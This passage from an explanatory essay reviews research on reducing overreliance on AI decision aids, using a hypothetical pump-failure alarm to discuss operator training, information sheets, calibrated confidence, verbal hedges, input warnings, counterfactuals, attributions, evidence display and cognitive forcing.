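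Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read how the dashboard produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

By some measures, the warning led to more checking. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group with only the basic description. But their choices were not significantly better for either job. They made an average of 4.39 of the five correct choices for each job, while the other group made 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72.

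Checking may still be useful. Participants who opened more pages generally chose better, and most people were already near the top of the scale. If the correlation for the first job is causal, the extra checking should have improved the warned group's score by about a quarter of an applicant. With around 30 people in each group, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference that small. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because operators who have looked at more screens may feel surer of a decision that is no better.

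The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. By contrast, students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator made fewer errors when told they would have to justify their performance. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that anyone in an experiment already expects to be judged, so the notice may have added little. Quoting a law is also a weak way to make someone feel responsible, but many organisations would do it that way, and nothing in this study suggests it would have much effect.

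Kupfer and colleagues also describe an older study that comes closer to what Article 14 requires. Participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system's output performed better than those who had no such instruction and those who were only prompted to verify. This is some evidence that understanding the bias helps, but these participants were also encouraged to check, which a notice in a manual might not do.

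### Introducing operators to the system's failures

Operators can also see the system fail before they have to depend on it. Kupfer and colleagues cite several studies of simulated process control, including one by Bahner and others (2008), in which participants experienced an aid's errors during training. The participants later checked the aid more and relied on it less. Kupfer and colleagues think experiencing errors may affect people more strongly than reading that errors are possible. These studies are also the research closest to the pump operator's job.

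Relying less on a system is no improvement if operators also reject its correct predictions. Experiments by Dietvorst, Nourani and their colleagues suggest that people who see a system's errors early may keep distrusting it. If a trainer starts with the pump model's ten worst alarms, operators could therefore ignore the next true one. A vendor who demonstrates only successes would lead them to trust the model too much.

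An introduction should probably mix the two. For example, the trainer could show operators 30 old alarms in random order, three of them false, and ask for a decision on each before revealing what happened to the pump. Two of the false alarms would come soon after a sensor replacement, to show operators where the model goes wrong. Because false alarms are as common in the exercise as in the plant, operators should not come away overestimating how often they occur. The trainer would also have to include some failures that the model missed, since an exercise made up only of alarms can't teach operators to question the absence of one.

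General courses on AI are less promising, because knowing that language models invent facts doesn't tell a doctor which facts in a particular answer are invented. In *Task 5*, another part of its guidance, the ICO says that training should cover the basics of machine learning and the limits, benefits and risks of decision-support systems. Elsewhere it says that training should prepare people to avoid both automation bias and unwarranted distrust. These aims are reasonable, but the physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of AI training, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

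Training also wears off, and operators have little reason to remember it when a system works well for months. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating the warnings regularly. They also suggest programming deliberate errors into the system and pointing them out when people miss them. A fake alarm in a plant could lead to a shutdown, so this is safer to do in a simulator.

### An information sheet for the pump model

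The sheet below uses invented figures. In the vendor's tests, 100 pumps failed, and the model raised 90 true alarms and 10 false ones.

| Item | What the sheet says | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model estimates whether this pump will fail within 24 hours. It does not decide whether to shut it down. | Treating the alarm as an order |
| Users | It is for control-room operators who can read the vibration trend. | Overreliance by someone who has no means of checking |
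| Inputs | It uses vibration, bearing temperature, discharge pressure and motor current. If a reading is missing or has not changed for an hour, ignore the prediction. | Acting on a false alarm from a faulty sensor, or trusting a dark panel when a sensor has stopped |
| Blind spots | It cannot detect leaks. It missed 10 failures in tests, and 8 of them began with a leaking seal. | Missing a leak because the panel is dark |
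| Training data | Only 2 of the 100 failures involved this make of pump. | Assuming that the test results apply fully to this pump |
| Performance | 9 out of 10 alarms were true. | Rejecting a true alarm |
| Known failures | Within two days of a sensor replacement, 7 out of 10 alarms were false. Inspect the pump before shutting it down. | Shutting down a healthy pump |
| Responsibility | You may overrule the model. Record your reason, and call the reliability engineer if you are unsure. | Following a doubtful alarm to avoid blame |
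| Date | The vendor last tested the model in March. Report any false alarm or missed failure. | Relying on figures that are no longer true |

The sheet's item on training data should give the number of failures and leave out the percentage detected. Suppose this make of pump had two failures and the model detected both. "100% detected" would be true but misleading, because two successes out of two are compatible with a real detection rate as low as 16%.

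Operators are unlikely to reread nine items during an alarm, so the plant should put the most useful ones where operators will need them. If the software has a record that a technician replaced a sensor yesterday, it can show the line about known failures beside the alarm and leave it out on other days. The line about leaks belongs on the checklist for the operator's rounds, because the panel will give no signal when that line applies.

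The responsibility item will help only if managers don't reprimand operators who overrule an alarm for a good reason and turn out to be wrong.

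## What can be shown beside a single prediction?

The information sheet prepares operators for the pump model's alarms in general. When the red panel lights up, the operator also needs information about that particular alarm, such as how likely it is to be true or where to look first. A vendor can add much of this to the panel without knowing how the model reached its prediction. The additions range from a single percentage to the vibration trend, and an operator can misread any of them.

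### Confidence

Suppose a vendor describes a pump model as catching 90% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An operator could easily take this to mean that nine alarms in ten are true. In fact, that depends on how often pumps fail. If 1% of 24-hour periods end in a failure, 10,000 periods would look like this:

| | Pump fails | Pump keeps running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
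| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because healthy periods are 99 times as common as failures. Nine in ten alarms from the model on the information sheet were true. To match that at this failure rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

An alarm with a 15% chance of being true is still worth having, because at the costs used earlier, even shutting the pump down would be cheaper than ignoring it. The 40-minute inspection wasn't worth the delay when nine alarms in ten were true, but it would now save about $44,000 per alarm compared with an immediate shutdown. An operator who knows the chance is 15% should therefore send the technician, but would have good reason not to if they believed it was 90%.

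A confidence display shows the probability of a failure beside each prediction. Operators can take this figure literally only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 15% of the alarms marked 15% come before a failure. To check this, the vendor takes past cases that the model was not trained on, groups them by the model's output, and counts how many in each group ended in a failure. If 15% of the cases with an output near 0.83 ended in a failure, the panel should show 15% for that output, not 83%.

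Raw outputs often need this correction. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and others that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. Because pump failures are rare, engineers may train the model on equal numbers of failing and healthy pumps, which is a common cause of poor calibration in such cases. With 100 of each, our model would raise 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be true. A panel in the plant that showed 95% would overstate the chance of failure about sixfold.

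A calibrated figure can still be uninformative. If 1% of pumps fail, a model that gives every pump a 1% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help operators tell which pumps are more likely to fail. A model's figures can also be right on average but wrong for some alarms, such as those that follow a sensor replacement.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested how people use a well-calibrated confidence score. They asked 72 online participants to judge from eight facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants answered, received information from an AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of the participants were told how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

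Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence chose its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Those who were shown it chose the AI's answer more often when confidence was above 80%, even in a version where they had to accept or reject the answer without seeing it. But their final answers were no more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people working alone were right 65% of the time. People were less accurate than the AI even when it was least confident, so those who rejected a doubtful prediction had no better answer to replace it with.

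With only nine people in each of its eight groups, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. But its explanation makes sense for the plant. An operator who sees low confidence knows that the model may be wrong, but still needs another way to check the pump, such as a technician's inspection.

#### When the figure is wrong

People seldom notice when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People followed wrong advice 28% of the time when the confidence figure was accurate and 41% when it was inflated. They rejected correct advice 73% of the time when the figure was accurate and 83% when it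 was understated. The AI improved people's accuracy by 12 percentage points when its confidence was accurate and by about 7 when it was too high or too low. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem.

The researchers then told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was accurate, too high or too low, and gave them feedback on their answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised this, and people followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not significantly improve. A plant would do better to correct the AI's stated confidence than to ask operators to discount it.

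Some researchers have deliberately adjusted the confidence figure that people see. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when a calibrated model had an extra correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and losses. It also describes a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence improved people's decisions. Overstatement could help wherever people rely too little on a good system, but that was not the problem in Li and colleagues' overconfident group. It is also risky in a plant, because an operator who discovers that "60%" means 40% has little reason to believe the next figure.

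### Uncertainty in words

A language model can signal uncertainty with a phrase instead of a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 people, before some of the same researchers ran the experiment with the fictional AI Theta. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

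| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked separately at the questions the AI got wrong. People whose AI never hedged answered 33% of these correctly. People whose AI sometimes hedged in the first person answered 52% correctly when it hedged and 44% when it didn't, so hearing some hedges may have made them warier of its other answers too. They still did worse than people without the AI, who answered 65% correctly. When the AI was right, first-person hedges lowered accuracy only from 92% to 89%, while impersonal hedges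 lowered it from 95% to 83%.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. Hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mainly lead operators to check correct answers. A hedge is worth an operator's time only if it appears more often on wrong predictions than on correct ones.

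Words for confidence are also less precise than they seem. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Language models may not use such phrases consistently either. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that in science answers by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, "almost certain" went with an average probability of 0.68 and "I think" with 0.71. If the vendor wants a sentence on the pump panel, "about 15 in 100 alarms like this come before a failure" leaves much less room for interpretation than "failure possible".

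### Warnings about the inputs

A confidence figure is reliable only if the current readings resemble the ones the vendor used to calibrate it. If a sensor has failed, the model may still produce a confident prediction. Some software replaces a missing reading with an average one, so a dead vibration sensor could make a failing pump look healthy.

The simplest check is for readings that are missing, physically impossible or unchanged for an hour, which software can flag without any knowledge of the model. A more advanced check measures how far the whole set of readings is from anything in the training data. This can catch strange combinations of ordinary values. For example, vibration of 6 mm per second is normal for a running pump and a motor current of zero is normal for a stopped one, but the two together suggest that a sensor is broken.

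A warning about suspect input data gives the operator a specific reason for doubt and something to check. An electrician who sees "Motor current unchanged for 70 minutes" knows which cable to inspect. The warning also doesn't make the prediction more persuasive, as a list of reasons might. For similar reasons, the FDA recommends that medical software flag missing or unexpected data. The case for these warnings rests more on engineering judgment than on experiments like those run on explanations.

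Operators can misread a warning, or the lack of one. A sensor that reads 10% too low may never leave its normal range, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that the readings are right. Unusual readings may also be accurate. A pump that is failing in a way the vendor has never recorded will produce readings unlike the training data, and an operator who takes the warning to mean a false alarm could let the pump break. The panel should therefore read "prediction unreliable, check the pump".

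Frequent warnings soon lose their value. The pump model makes a prediction every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of these, the operator would see one or two false warnings a day. With 50 pumps, there would be 72 a day.

### Similar past cases

The panel could also show the past situations most like tonight's and what happened to the pump in each. The vendor would need an archive of cases with known outcomes and a rule for deciding which are similar. If the rule gives one degree of bearing temperature the same weight as 1 mm per second of vibration, temperature will largely determine which cases appear, because it varies by dozens of degrees while vibration varies by only a few millimetres per second.

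Past cases give the operator some evidence that doesn't come from the model's prediction. If only two of the ten most similar cases ended in a pump failure, the operator might order an inspection before shutting the pump down. But if the display shows only three cases and two of them ended in failure, the true failure rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

The archive may be misleading, because if a pump is shut down but not inspected, nobody learns whether the alarm was true. The software may also show only cases that match the prediction. If it showed three failed pumps under a failure alarm, the operator would see what a failure looks like, but not how many pumps with nearly the same readings ran for another year. To help someone judge the alarm, the panel also has to include the healthy pumps with the most similar readings.

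Haag's imprecise result for example-based explanations doesn't show whether such a panel would help, because that category can include both balanced and one-sided sets of cases.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction, such as "with vibration below 5 mm per second, there would be no alarm". Software finds one by altering the readings and rerunning the model until its output falls below the threshold. It doesn't need access to the model's parameters, and anyone can check the result by entering the altered readings. A counterfactual can therefore be exactly true of an opaque model, although it describes only a small part of the model's behaviour.

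A counterfactual explanation may be most useful for showing how much an alarm depends on accurate measurement. Suppose the alarm would clear if the bearing were one degree cooler, but the temperature sensor is accurate only to within two degrees. The operator then has a good reason to measure the bearing's temperature again before acting. If the bearing would have to be 15 degrees cooler, a two-degree sensor error couldn't explain the alarm.

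A prediction usually has many counterfactuals. Tonight's alarm might clear with 2 mm per second less vibration, with a bearing nine degrees cooler, or with a smaller drop in both. If the panel shows only one of these, the operator may think that no other reading matters. Some changes may also be physically unrealistic. A badly worn bearing tends to run hot and vibrate, so a pump with as much wear as tonight's may never run without vibration.

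The most serious misreading is to take a counterfactual as advice. An operator who reads "with vibration below 5 mm per second, there would be no alarm" might slow the pump until the vibration drops. The alarm would stop, but the bearing would be just as worn. The counterfactual describes what would change the model's output, which may not save the pump. Haag found no clear benefit from counterfactual explanations.

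### Feature attributions

The Shapley method, a widely used way of calculating feature attributions, starts from a baseline, such as the readings of an average pump. It replaces these with tonight's readings one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Each input's effect can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. Four inputs have 24 possible orders, but 20 inputs have more than two quintillion, so software often approximates the average.

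Even an exact calculation can fail to show what an operator needs to know. Suppose model A raises an alarm only when vibration is high and the bearing is hot, while model B raises one when either is true. Tonight both conditions are true, so both models raise an alarm.

| | Model A: both needed | Model B: either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to vibration | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution to bearing temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
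| If the vibration reading was false | The alarm clears | The alarm stays on |

Model A raises the alarm when the second of the two readings is added, and model B raises it when the first is added. Each reading comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so the two models produce the same scores. A counterfactual would have distinguished the models, and an operator who has just found a loose vibration sensor should respond differently to each.

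The baseline also affects the scores. If the average pump in the training data runs cooler than this make normally does, the bearing temperature will get a high score every night. LIME's simplified formula is another source of error.

Zhang and colleagues hoped that attributions would reveal uncertainty indirectly. When a model's confidence is low, perhaps no input stands out, and people may take this as a reason for doubt. They gave nine people the income task with a chart of Shapley scores in place of a confidence figure. These people chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of model confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction. Their final answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Nine people are far too few to settle the question, but Haag, who combined a much larger body of studies, also found only a small average benefit from attributions.

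### Marked regions and typical examples

Software can show an attribution on an image by marking the part that mattered. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared this with showing an example of the predicted diagnosis. In the study, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases. In half of the design, the advice came with boxes around the important areas, and in the other half it came with a typical X-ray of the condition the AI had named, shown beside the patient's own.

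| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, the boxes clearly did better. The small difference when it was wrong could easily be due to chance, and the researchers note that they had too few such cases to be sure. At these rates, the boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses overall if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time.

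But the boxes don't seem to have helped physicians tell good advice from bad. Physicians moved towards the AI's diagnosis more quickly with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this speed simple trust. Physicians also spent less time on advice with boxes. They didn't rate it as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the type of explanation was affecting them.

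When the AI was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if it displayed high confidence, and radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by high confidence combined with a precise box, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low confidence combined with a vague example. They had set the confidence at random, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

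Everyone in the experiment saw the advice with an explanation, so it's unclear whether the boxes helped or the typical examples hurt. Three radiologists created all the explanations by hand, and a real model's boxes could be less sensible. The result doesn't count against showing past cases with their outcomes, because each physician saw a single example chosen to match the AI's diagnosis and no X-ray of a similar patient who turned out to have something else.

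### Evidence the operator can check

The panel could open the vibration trend instead of describing how the model used the vibration readings. For a language model, the equivalent is the source document for an answer. The software needs a reliable way to find the relevant record and permission to display it, but it doesn't need to know how the model works. Fok and Weld argue that this kind of addition can also let someone verify an answer with little effort.

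In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence alongside written explanations. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and got half of them wrong. Participants could open two documents on the same screen before deciding whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

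One group also got an explanation of the AI's verdict, another got an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third got neither.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Share of people who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

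All three groups used correct verdicts much more often than wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference. But people with explanations were less likely to read all the documents, so the explanations partly replaced the evidence, though this did no measurable harm in this experiment. Some participants said they had caught errors by noticing that an explanation didn't match the documents, which required having both.

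The evidence probably helped people reject wrong verdicts, but everyone had access to it, so the experiment can't show how much. The option to do more research also made it easy to avoid a wrong verdict without knowing the right answer. In pilot sessions, the researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

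Where information is placed seems to affect whether people look at it. In the Theta experiment, most participants never opened a linked source, while only 3 of Warren and colleagues' 208 participants never opened a document. The studies differed in other ways, including their tasks, but putting the vibration trend on the panel should still get more operators to look at it than putting it behind a link.

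Evidence can mislead when someone else selects it, just as true statements under an alarm can mislead if they omit the flat vibration trend. Numbers can also make evidence look stronger than it is. When Warren and colleagues hid where their documents came from, some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. An operator might likewise trust a precise-looking vibration chart without checking whether the sensor is still attached.

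### Which additions expose errors?

Operators are most likely to catch a wrong prediction when they also see information that could contradict it, such as input warnings, the raw trend, and past cases that include healthy pumps. Of these, showing evidence has the best experimental support, although that support is indirect. A calibrated confidence figure helps operators decide which alarms deserve a long inspection, but it can't show what is wrong with a prediction.

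Attributions and typical examples are more likely to make people accept a prediction. They start from the model's answer and show what fits it, so they seldom include evidence against it. In a small experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident after seeing explanations, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Explanations that follow familiar reasoning can have a similar effect. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of radiologists judging how far cancers had spread, found that the explanations closest to clinical reasoning produced the strongest trust. Explanations that let radiologists check individual lesions exposed some local errors, but not errors in the AI's overall classification of the cancer.

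*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, however, describes an experiment in which explanations helped radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 79.1% with an unexplained AI and 83.8% with an explained one. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from the healthy images, where accuracy would have risen from about 68% to 77%. The explanations apparently helped radiologists dismiss false alarms without missing more lesions, perhaps because a radiologist can see on an X-ray whether a lesion is there.

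The pump operator can't tell from a score of 0.41 whether a bearing is worn. A better panel would show that about 15 in 100 such alarms come before a failure, warn the operator if a sensor has stopped or a technician has just replaced one, and display all four readings for the past 24 hours. The attributions could go to the reliability engineer, who has time to find out why "sensor type B" keeps ranking first.

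## Does changing when and how a prediction appears reduce overreliance?

A plant can also change when and how operators see the model's predictions without changing the model itself. For example, the panel could hide the prediction until the operator has assessed the pump, or it could list the evidence for and against a failure without giving the model's answer. Researchers often call such measures friction because they slow down a decision that operators could otherwise make at a glance.

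In several experiments, friction led people to follow fewer wrong predictions. It can also lead them to reject more correct ones, so it may increase total errors if the model is accurate enough.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a rule that makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring a doctor to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for advice from an AI:

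- People answer alone, then see the AI's suggestion and can change their answer.
- People wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message tells them that the AI is processing the image.
- People see the suggestion only if they click a button to ask for it.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. This is how people did on the first choice:

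| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without it. Accuracy across all meals barely changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. Three quarters of the suggestions were right, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain. The result supports a blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), which urges some caution about the idea that a small nudge to think can have a big effect.

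The three rules did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. They may also work for different reasons. Someone who has to ask for a suggestion can avoid a wrong one by never asking, without noticing a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may reduce overreliance by making the task harder. There is little support for this in the participants' ratings of the task's difficulty, which were 2.84 out of 5 with forcing and 2.86 with immediate suggestions.

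#### Who disliked it, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, though, the dislike was mild. People rated their desire to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance, but they found the system significantly more complex with forcing.

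The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. But this correlation may arise partly because people who noticed the AI's mistakes then had a good reason to dislike the system.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort, and used it to split the participants in half. With forcing, the half who enjoyed effort more followed wrong suggestions 57% of the time instead of 77%. The other half followed them 37% of the time instead of 50%, which was not a significant change. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between the two groups.

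The evidence that forcing helped one group more than the other is weak for first choices. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right first choices by 21 percentage points in one group and 17 in the other, and both gains were significant. The people who enjoyed effort less had followed fewer wrong suggestions to begin with, largely because they made more mistakes of their own. The evidence is stronger when both choices count, because only the group who enjoyed effort more improved significantly, from 2% to 11%.

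Forcing measures don't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested these measures in single sessions. An operator who has to enter a judgement before every prediction might think carefully for the first week and then start typing "OK" without thinking. Waits also add up when cases are frequent. For a radiologist who reads 100 images a day, a 30-second wait per image adds 50 minutes, unless they use that time to examine the image.

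Professionals may put up with more extra effort than the people in these experiments. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects this in fields such as healthcare and law, but thinks consumers will usually abandon a system that demands effort. If so, a plant that introduces such a rule should explain its purpose to operators.

### Who answers first?

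In a human-first protocol, people answer before seeing the AI's prediction, while in an AI-first protocol they see it from the start. The main argument for human-first is that people can't anchor on a prediction they haven't seen. They also have to look at the evidence at least once. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation after deciding alone.

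Other comparisons are less favourable to answering first. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Fogliato and others that found no significant difference in accuracy between answering before and after seeing the AI's prediction. It also discusses studies of radiologists, including a 2022 one by Fogliato and others. Answering first can make people less likely to adopt an AI's errors, but it also made the radiologists less likely to use its advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. People who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, and found the AI more practical.

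Answering before seeing the AI's prediction doesn't eliminate overreliance. In Rosbach's study, pathologists made their own estimates first and still gave up correct ones for the AI's wrong ones. They might have done worse if they had seen the AI's estimates first, but the study did not test that.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, also object that the person and the AI still analyse the case separately. After committing to an answer, the person has to work backwards from the AI's output to make sense of it, and may now be anchored on their own view rather than the AI's. An operator who has just recorded that the pump is sound may look for reasons to dismiss a true alarm.

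A human-first rule is also hard to apply to alarms. The pump model makes 144 predictions a day, and no operator can judge the pump before each one. If the software prompted operators for a judgement only when the model predicted a failure, they would soon realise that the prompt itself was an alarm. To prevent this, the software would have to prompt them at random times as well. Those prompts would also make operators look at the pump while the panel is dark, which might catch some failures that the model misses.

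Human-first protocols are better suited to work where people have to examine every case anyway. A radiologist can read a scan before opening the AI's findings because the scan is already on their list, so they don't need an AI warning to prompt them to look at it.

### Support without a recommendation

Software can also help with a decision without showing its prediction. In the simplest version, people see only the explanation. An operator might see that vibration and bearing temperature were the most important inputs, but not whether the model expected a failure. According to Le and colleagues, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tried this, hoping people would process the explanation more carefully, and found that it could help them learn and make better decisions.

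Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes going further than cognitive forcing. He compares two advisers. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most systems that explain their predictions work like Bluster. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's answer, because the explanation still covers just the answer the AI prefers.

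Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The software may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which ones to examine and makes the decision. In support, Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists solving a clinical problem. The trainees who did best quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

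In the plant, the operator might ask about two possible causes of the alarm, a worn bearing and a loose vibration sensor. High vibration would support both, while a normal bearing temperature would count against the worn bearing. A feature attribution might show only that vibration contributed most to the alarm.

#### Weighing the evidence

Le and colleagues turned Miller's idea into a working system using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

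weight of evidence = log (probability of the reading if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the reading if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose tonight's bearing temperature is ten times as likely in a failing pump as in a healthy one. Its weight is +1, using base-10 logarithms. Suppose also that the vibration trend is flat, which is four times as likely in a healthy pump as in a failing one. Its weight is −0.6. The total is +0.4, so the two readings together make the odds of failure about 2.5 times as high as before.

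This lets an operator discard one piece of evidence and keep the rest. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores the weight a system gives to dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion. Similarly, an operator who knows the temperature sensor is faulty could drop the +1 and keep the −0.6.

The total can still mislead. Le and colleagues' model treats the readings as independent once the hypothesis is fixed. But a worn bearing often heats up because it is vibrating, so adding separate weights for heat and vibration would count some of the same evidence twice. The weights also come from a model trained on past cases. If none of those cases involved a loose sensor, the software has no sound basis for weighing evidence that a sensor is loose.

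#### How the idea did in an experiment

To test evaluative AI, Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong for half of them.

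| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every price worked best overall. Compared with showing the prediction, it reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points but increased rejection of right ones by 6.6 points. People's confidence also matched the correctness of their answers slightly better. Using the extra evidence did not take significantly longer, although Miller had expected his approach to require more mental effort.

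Explaining the prediction while hiding it worked much worse. In a follow-up study, 95 people wrote down the reasons for their choices. Those who saw evidence for only the hidden prediction often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported. Le and colleagues think explanations without predictions may have worked better for Gajos and Mamykina because the explanations in that study were more clearly connected to the answer.

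Nobody in the experiment judged the houses without the model, so the 53.3% measures only agreement. We can't tell whether the evidence still pulled people towards wrong answers or simply failed to correct them.

The evidence probably did pull people toward the wrong price in at least one case. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for every price chose medium. Showing evidence for and against a price doesn't protect people when the model gets the direction of that evidence wrong.

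The participants were also members of the public judging a single type of case. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the same approach to pictures of skin cancer, but it does not show that doctors make fewer mistakes with the tool. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that come up rarely and allow time to explore. He acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence, as they have ignored explanations.

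He also warns against assuming that slow, deliberate thinking is always better, citing a 2003 study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did significantly better than working methodically through hypotheses. An experienced operator who recognises the sound of a failing bearing may gain nothing from having to fill in a table about it.

### Leaving a step to the operator

Designers can also show part of a solution and leave the rest to the user. In a maze, for instance, the AI might highlight the first half of its path. According to *AI Watchdog*, people in one experiment relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution.

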